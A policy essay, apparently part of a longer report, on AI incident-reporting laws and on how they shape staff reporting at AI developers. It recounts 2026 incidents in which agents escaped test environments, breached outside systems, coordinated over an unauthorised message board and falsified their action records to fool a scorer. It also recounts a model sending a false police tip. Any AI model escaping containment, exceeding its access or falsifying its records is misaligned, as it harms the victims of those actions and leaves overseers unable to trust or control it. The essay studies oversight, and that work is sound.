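A duty to monitor removes the choice of whether to look. If the law requires chart reviews or product tests, the organisation incurs *k* whatever it expects to find. But it can still monitor poorly, by testing only the safest product or giving the work to one overworked employee. Medicare has long required hospitals to track harm, and they still miss about half of it. At GM, NHTSA tried to check the quality of monitoring as well as compliance, by requiring better data analysis and then meeting with the company to work through hypothetical defects.

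Imputed knowledge lets the organisation choose how to look for problems and doesn't require the regulator to prove a motive. But it usually matters only after a problem has surfaced. In the model, with reporting at 40 and *L* doubled to 200, the organisation looks only if problems surface more than a quarter of the time. Imputed knowledge would therefore do little about drug errors, most of which nobody outside the hospital could recognise. A company that honestly missed a faint warning may also face the same penalty as one that ignored a clear warning, because any warning looks clearer after an accident.

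Counting every capable employee's knowledge as the company's also gives managers a reason to collect bad news quickly, since the company is responsible for it anyway. But it turns a junior engineer's email into evidence of when the company knew, which gives lawyers a reason to teach her to write less. The EPA's standards for chemical companies partly address this problem by ensuring that she gets an answer and learns where else she can report.

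Protecting audits makes it less risky for companies to look for problems, without making written warnings more dangerous. Experience with American environmental audits suggests that companies mostly report small violations unless they also expect inspections. The Southwest Airlines case showed that protection also needs to depend on the company fixing the problem.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose protection for organisations that look for problems and heavier penalties for those that don't. This would be difficult to apply because a regulator would have to judge how hard an organisation had looked. The regulator could ask for records of what staff tested, what they reported and what managers did next, but the organisation would have to trust that those records would not be used against it in court.

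## What must AI developers report, and what must they offer staff who raise concerns?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models now have reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It has a knowledge trigger, because a company's deadline to report an incident runs from "discovering" it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU regulates the same companies through its AI Act. In October 2026 the White House also demanded reports, though no statute requires them.

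SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations or have begun training one on that scale. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer has to report only critical safety incidents, which are of four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
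2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, or escape control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the definition, however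 large.

Sources differ on the first kind of incident. The Institute includes thefts of weights that cause loss of property, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, mentions only death and injury, as does the Illinois law. Under this narrower definition, a rival could steal a very valuable model without causing a critical safety incident, as long as nobody was killed or injured.

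Only the fourth kind resembles a near miss, because a model can deceive its developer without harming anyone. The company itself judges whether the deception "materially" raised catastrophic risk, much as hospital managers judge whether harm was serious enough to report.

### How long a company has, and what it must disclose

Under SB 53, a company must report a safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the company discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, does not specify whose discovery starts these deadlines. A company may amend its report if it learns more, so it has less reason to wait until it is certain.

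The report is short. It includes the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to name any employee or explain the cause. Members of the public can also report incidents to the OES, but the OES has to review only the reports that developers send.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Its reporting deadline is 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

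Illinois also starts the reporting period earlier than California. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours run from when the developer learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds logs on a Monday showing that a model hid its actions from monitoring software, and the safety team confirms a week later that this was a critical safety incident. If the logs alone supported a reasonable belief, the Illinois deadline would fall on Thursday, four days before the team confirmed the incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the team confirmed it, and so report as late as 22 days after the engineer found the logs.

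California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to report, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Illinois can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller developers must also report, but they face no fine under these laws if they don't.

### Confidential, but not privileged

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain a company's report the way Danish journalists obtained pilots' reports. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year from January 2027, and Illinois will do so from January 2029.

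The exemption does not stop officials from using a report against the company. In California, the OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. Illinois companies must send each report directly to both the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General, who sues for fines. Reason advised against having the same body receive reports and seek penalties.

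Developers can be fined for failing to report an incident, but not for having one. However, large developers must also publish a safety framework and can be fined for not following it, which an incident report could reveal. For example, if a company promised to monitor every test and then reports that a model misbehaved in an unmonitored one, it gives the state evidence that it broke its framework. Neither law offers immunity in exchange for the report.

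### Which employees the states protect

SB 53 gives its widest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. She can report the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

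The Institute for Law & AI thinks this group could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The OES is also missing from the list of people an engineer can tell. If she warned the OES about a danger that broke no law, this protection would not cover her, even though the OES receives the company's own reports. Illinois includes its emergency agency in the equivalent list.

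California's general labour law protects other employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, including a company's failure to report a critical safety incident. The Institute suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody goes to the Attorney General by mistake.

Three gaps in these protections matter for internal reporting. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An employee who fears that a model could kill 40 people has no protection unless the company is breaking a law, because 40 deaths is below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop.

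New York's general whistleblower law is broader in two of these respects. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety even if fewer than 50 lives are at stake.

California and Illinois also require large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations of the law and dangers from catastrophic risks. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. These rules address the complaint of nurses who called their hospital's reporting system a black hole, and they make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report.

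An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports an honest but poorly founded worry, her name leaks and her manager punishes her, she may have no claim under SB 53. People who report early, before they have much evidence, are the most likely to be in this position.

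From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to enforce its safety rules. Because the auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the audit, they could learn how the company handles staff concerns without waiting for an incident.

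### Europe asks for the cause as well

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, but companies that refuse, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

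Signatories have a different deadline for each type of harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A theft of model weights is therefore reportable in Europe even if nobody gets hurt. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. European officials can learn much more from this than California's can from a short statement. But the company must also hand over the kind of analysis that American hospitals have fought hardest to keep out of court, and the people who write it will know that a regulator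 will read it.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models date from August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code also comes closer than the American laws to requiring a just culture. Signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, maintain channels for concerns, and keep risk managers independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. They promise to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year, and not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts are governed by EU law have also been able to rely on the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which, unlike SB 53, covers family members. Staff anywhere can contact the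 AI Office through its online tool.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The provider is usually the company that sells the finished system, and that company may not have trained the model inside it. Providers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The Act scheduled its main high-risk rules for August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

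### What Washington can demand

In October 2026, the federal government asked for more, but with less legal backing. After Anthropic disclosed that a test model had filed visa applications on a government website, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) They called the process "not optional", but *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that they gave no penalties or means of enforcement. They also did not define an incident.

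Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, but it put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of building a reporting system (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Companies may therefore feel they have to report even though no statute requires it.

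The task force's statement also told companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and offered nothing to employees who had made a mistake. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warned that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, could help a prosecutor or a plaintiff as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software company Emergent. If so, this would be a form of safe harbour for companies, but not for their staff.

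The clearest federal definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document from NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on its task or the operator's means of overseeing it. The incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. An attack in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving would not count, because the agent was following instructions. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

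Suppose a model under test finds a password that an engineer left in a file and uses it to leave the test environment. This is a control incident even if the model does no damage. If a colleague notices the password first and removes it, the event could be a near miss. California would probably not require the company to report either event unless the model had also deceived the company in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

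The ten practices range from technical controls and staff drills to notifying the government. They include agreeing in advance on criteria for scoring the severity of incidents and near misses, which would leave managers less room to play one down afterwards. The practices could also gain some legal force through state law. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the document's reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A company that chose this route and then failed to follow the guidance would be breaking California law.

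A federal bill that the Institute for Law & AI has analysed would require AI developers nationwide to report incidents, under rules similar to California's and New York's.

### Who has to report, and who gets protection

The four contrasts that matter most to a worker deciding whether to speak up look like this for AI companies:

| Rule | Who has to report | Who receives the details | Can a report lead to punishment? | What it covers |
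|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and Illinois | The company | State officials | Yes | Serious harm, and some deception by models |
| EU, general-purpose models | The company | The European AI Office | Yes | Serious harm and cybersecurity breaches |
| EU, high-risk systems | The company | National authorities | Yes | Serious harm |
| White House demand | The company | Federal officials, those affected and the public | Unclear | Any "incident" |
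| Federal practices | Nobody, as they are voluntary | Government, those affected and the public | They set no penalties | Control incidents and near misses |

New York's law closely follows California's, so the first row covers both. None of these rules requires individual employees to report anything, so an engineer at an AI company can't say that the law required her to report, as a Danish nurse can.

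The White House demand and the duties to report incidents bind only the company. The whistleblower provisions in the state laws, the Code of Practice and the EU directive do protect individuals, but they were written for staff who accuse their employer, not staff who admit a mistake. If the engineer who left the password in the file reports it herself, the company may not be able to punish her for the report, but these laws do not stop it from disciplining her for the error. American pilots whose reports qualify for the airlines' voluntary programme are promised protection from punishment for both, at least when the airline has no other evidence.

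### California's plan to require more

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that a state agency developed with four outside experts to strengthen SB 53. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The announcement did not specify which further incidents companies would have to report, or whether staff who report them would gain new protection.

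The proposal is not yet law. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. If legislators extend the duty to near misses, many more of the problems that engineers notice in ordinary work could be reported to the state. The terms on which the state receives those reports would then matter to far more employees than under current law.

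## How might these laws change what staff at AI developers flag internally?

If California extends its reporting duty to near misses, the state will depend on engineers who notice a model behaving oddly and tell somebody. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show how easily this can fail. In the companies' own accounts, the problem was mostly that people did not look or did not realise that what they saw was important, and neither company describes staff who were afraid to speak up.

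### When it happened and when anyone knew

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill.

California considered the breach to be below its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to, because Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

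Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left them connected. In a separate case, a Claude model working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

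| Incident | Happened | Company detected it | Company told those affected | Company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Claude model sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

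Most of the delay came before detection. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, who called the overall delay unacceptable. In the other two cases, the companies contacted those affected within a few days of finding out. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even if the law had covered these incidents, it would have limited only the time between discovery and reporting, which was already fairly short. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

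The California threshold is also hard for an engineer to apply. Without serious harm, an incident counts only if a model has deceived its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the breach might have involved deception but that the increase in catastrophic risk would be harder to establish.

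They wrote in July, when little was known, and the case for deception has become stronger since. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research later examined the agents' records at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had researched ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions to fool the test's scorer. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained some successful, small-scale falsification. Whether this materially raised catastrophic risk is still a matter of judgement. If specialist lawyers can't settle that question with the facts in front of them, an engineer is unlikely to settle it from one strange log entry.

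### Had anyone noticed earlier?

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs on at least three occasions. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents communicate without permission, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and the message board but decided that the test did not need to stop.

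On 5 July, after an internal system crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the system offline and rebuilt it. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not know the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

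OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. It has not fully explained why they didn't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a continuing review of the practices that shaped its response.

One likely reason is that the June alert came from a test of hacking. When a model is supposed to attack something, a real attack can look like a normal part of the test, much as hospital staff can mistake harm from treatment for a symptom of the illness. OpenAI also found that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety incident and security incident, which may have left it unclear who should handle it. Neither explanation involves fear, but the company wrote this account itself, and anyone who had kept quiet out of fear would be missing from it.

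Less is known about Anthropic. The company wrote that neither it nor its testing partner had known about the misconfiguration before the review. Someone could still have seen unexpected network traffic without recognising it as a problem. In August, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed anything unusual before 23 July. Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that the company had not addressed the question in its reply or fully explained its rules for escalating incidents to leadership.

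Anthropic admitted a related weakness in its model training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These reviewers had the same power as a hospital manager who classifies an incident as minor. For tests rather than training, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact, so staff could not flag problems in transcripts that nobody had looked at.

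The outside investigators at OpenAI could not fill these gaps because their work did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation process. What the public knows about the warning in May therefore comes from OpenAI.

### Where a flag goes

The team that saw the message board in May had no complaint against the company, so it had no obvious reason to use the anonymous channel that California requires large developers to run. Someone who notices something odd is more likely to mention it to her own team or to whoever is on call. Whether the report goes beyond them depends on the company's escalation rules.

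OpenAI is rewriting its rules to list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The new protocol will cover what employees notice as well as automated alerts. It will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause a run or notify outsiders.

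This looks like the most useful change so far for internal reporting, because it would have required the team in May to pass on what it saw without first deciding whether the behaviour was dangerous. OpenAI adopted the plan after a damaging breach, so the plan is not evidence that reporting laws improve internal procedures.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing an automated flag. It has also added a monitor for high-risk tests that can block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a person. In its account of the three incidents, it referred to a "blameless postmortem culture", meaning that reviews of failures should look for causes rather than culprits. This was its reason for approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although its partner shared in the mistake. That is a decent way to treat a partner, but an engineer who left the connection open still wouldn't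 know from it what will happen to her.

Flagging a problem can also seriously disrupt colleagues' work. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI stopped all training of the model mainly responsible for the breach. By contrast, a nurse's report about a drug error seldom closes the ward. A researcher who suspects that her message could halt a project may hesitate even if she has never thought about a regulator. A legal duty could help by letting her say that she had to report the problem, if her company has turned that duty into a rule that staff must follow.

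People other than staff also see problems. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use its models for purposes outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If contractors are often the first to know of such problems, California's AI law has a serious gap in not protecting them.

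### One unexpected connection under three laws

Suppose a researcher at a large Californian developer reads the logs of a training run and sees that an agent contacted an outside server. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, and the researcher set up its environment herself. She doesn't know who owns the server or what the agent did there. Her manager can pause the run, and a company lawyer decides whether to tell the state. The following prediction is based on how people in hospitals, airlines and other companies have behaved.

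Under a narrow duty like California's present one, the researcher has little to fear from the law and no legal reason to hurry. As far as she knows, nobody is hurt, so she may just correct the setting and mention it to her team. Her manager, who has a run to finish, can honestly call the connection a configuration bug. The lawyer probably never hears about it. If the lawyer does, she will advise that the event is not reportable, and she may ask staff not to write that the model "deceived" anyone unless they are sure, since deception is part of the legal test. General Motors gave similar advice about the word "stall", with bad results.

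Now suppose that California requires the company to report any unauthorised outside connection within 72 hours, and can fine it $1 million for failing to report one. The state can also use the report to show that the company broke its own published safety framework. The manager then has a strong reason to find out about every connection. If he asks for reports and thanks people for them, the researcher may speak up sooner than she would have under the narrow duty.

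But her message could start the 72-hour period and become evidence of a violation she caused. She may prefer to phone, or to fix the setting and say nothing. The lawyer will want to run the investigation so that legal privilege might cover it, and to limit who sees the findings, as lawyers often do after a data breach. The state would get its report on time, but engineers on another team whose environment has the same fault might never hear about it. The company would also have less reason to search its old logs, because every search could turn up more events to report.

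In the third version, the duty is just as broad but comes with a safe harbour. The company pays no penalty if it reports promptly, preserves the logs and fixes the cause, and the state can't use the report against it. The manager wants to hear about the connection quickly, because the company could lose its protection if it delays. The lawyer recommends reporting but points out that the safe harbour does not bind private litigants or the European authorities. Her worry is realistic, since the Hugging Face breach prompted a lawsuit against OpenAI, as ABC News reported, so she may still try to keep the written analysis short.

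The researcher gains least from the safe harbour, because it protects the company from fines but leaves her relying on her manager's goodwill to avoid a bad performance review. To change that, the law would have to stop the company from punishing her for an honest mistake that she reports herself, with an exception for recklessness. Denmark's aviation law and the American airline programme both protect the individual who reports. The state would also have to check that the company had closed the connection, or it could repeat the FAA's mistake with Southwest Airlines.

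### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI wants lawmakers to extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. It points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached and the developers' own announcements, rather than through existing reporting laws.

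The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body, disagrees about near misses. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary channels are generally better for reporting them. It warns that overly broad duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily, and could bury serious reports under trivial ones. The forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which would have to file the reports. The paper came out in May 2026, before the summer's incidents, and offered no data on how companies had responded to broad duties.

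The forum was also writing about what companies share with each other and with governments, so its argument does not automatically apply to what staff tell managers. A company could respond to a broad duty by restricting what staff write down, as in the case of the researcher, or just as easily by training them to recognise the events it now has to report.

The worry about volume is reasonable. During a month-long freeze on changes to its training environments in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from misconfiguration to tasks on which a model could cheat. If each counted as a near miss, officials would struggle to find the important ones. The voluntary federal guidance defines a near miss more narrowly, which would avoid much of this problem.

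The forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause. Anthropic's experience supports this. In July, it described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, mostly blaming the test setup rather than the models' own tendencies. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. If a law had required an explanation within days, the regulator would have received the wrong one. California's short report, which companies can amend later, is a better model for early reporting.

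However, a company can't voluntarily share a warning that never left the team that noticed it. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May, and the public learned of this on 26 August, after the breach had forced an investigation. A duty to report near misses would not have forced that team to speak up either, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to tell staff beforehand that they had to escalate unauthorised internet access.

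Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that if a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing it badly or not at all. A reporting duty that starts only when a company knows about a problem creates the same incentive not to look. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody is punished for discovering a problem.

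Anthropic's experience suggests that this concern is realistic. Anthropic voluntarily searched its test records and disclosed what it found within a week, and a congressman then wrote to say that its answers were insufficient. His questions were legitimate, but a developer that had never searched its records would have had no incidents to be questioned about. Arnold and Llerena observed that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

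The three positions can be partly reconciled. A law could require a short report of a few observable events, such as a model making an unauthorised connection to an outside system, and leave other anomalies to voluntary sharing. An engineer can tell whether a connection was unauthorised much more easily than whether it raised catastrophic risk. The law could also set a minimum standard for searching test records. The case for a safe harbour is less certain, because the published accounts from 2026 describe people who misjudged what they saw, which immunity would not correct. A safe harbour may become more useful if a broader duty gives staff something to fear.

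### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators give staff someone else to talk to. The METR and Redwood researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI defined the period they would examine and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

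Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern had influenced some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation is in a similar position to a nurse who depends on her manager, although the evaluator can leave more easily.

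METR's agreement with Anthropic goes further by letting METR speak to employees and letting those employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Under the agreement, an employee who had seen something strange could tell an investigator who has no power over her pay and can't fine her employer. NASA plays a similar role for American pilots, but it also removes identifying details from their reports. Evaluators would need to promise staff confidentiality just as clearly, which is difficult in a small team where a manager can guess who spoke.

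The prospect of outside review had an effect before METR finished its investigation. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no other cases as serious.

An investigation that begins after a breach starts too late to catch the kind of warning that OpenAI's staff had in May. Evaluators on site between incidents can hear about such warnings while they still seem minor. But staff may come to see a permanent evaluator as an inspector, particularly if it publishes what it learns, and they would then have the usual reasons to be cautious about what they tell it.

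### How far do hospitals and airlines resemble AI developers?

The biggest difference from hospitals is that an AI developer can keep a record of almost everything its models do. A patient's chart leaves out errors that staff never noticed, but Anthropic could review what its models had done months later. In this respect a developer is more like an airline with flight recorders, so it should lose less information than a hospital would when staff are afraid to report incidents.

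An invented example shows how monitors limit the effect of a drop in staff reporting. Suppose that models escape from their test environments 100 times in a year, that monitors flag 60 of the escapes, and that staff independently notice and report a fifth of all escapes. The company learns of the 60 flagged escapes and 8 of the other 40, or 68 in total. If a new law halves staff reporting, it still learns of 64. A hospital that had 100 incidents and relied on staff reports alone would go from learning of 20 to learning of 10.

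This assumes that somebody acts on the monitors' flags. Suppose that reviewers also become nervous and dismiss half of the flags as false positives. The monitors then contribute 30 escapes, and staff add a tenth of the remaining 70, for a total of 37. Monitoring therefore makes reporting depend on the candour of fewer people, and a law that frightens those who review alerts could do far more harm than one that frightens everybody else.

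Monitors can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught its incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident that most worried the company, because they accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. Other monitors would have caught it. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI show that an agent may also be able to alter the record. A person who still has doubts could be most valuable in these cases.

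Another difference is that the error is often the model's. A researcher who reports that an agent broke into a server is not confessing to anything, so she should feel less shame than the nurse with the lidocaine bag. But a human decision usually lies behind the model's behaviour. Someone may have misunderstood how the test environment worked or, as with the false police tip, written instructions that banned logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms. The people who made those decisions are well placed to explain the failure but have the most reason to keep quiet, so a just culture would need to protect them in particular.

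AI researchers have no professional licence to lose. This removes one of the fears that keep nurses and pilots quiet, but it also leaves a regulator with less to offer them. California can't make AI researchers a promise comparable to the FAA's promise to pilots, because researchers risk their jobs and their reputations with colleagues, which their employers and colleagues control.

Developers also have no equivalent of the pilots' unions, which can withdraw from the reporting programme if an airline breaks its promise. A researcher at an AI company would have to enforce a similar promise alone, probably by suing. An airline-style programme for AI developers would need somebody to take the union's place, such as an elected staff representative. An outside evaluator could do part of the job but does not answer to the staff.

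### What nobody has counted

No AI developer appears to have published figures on how many problems its staff flagged before and after California's law took effect in January 2026, so any claim about the law's effect on internal reporting is a prediction. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, because models became much more capable during the year and the July incidents made staff more alert.

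Developers' logs offer a way around this problem that hospitals lack. Once a year, a developer could search its old logs with the same method, count the serious events, and check how many a person had flagged at the time, which would give a reporting rate rather than a count. If several developers published their rates for 2026, researchers would have a baseline from before the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. There may be no good comparison group, because the laws will apply to the leading developers at the same time, but a clear change in the rate would still be far better evidence than anyone has now. Developers would have to keep their logs, though, and they would have a reason not to if a law made it risky to search old ones.
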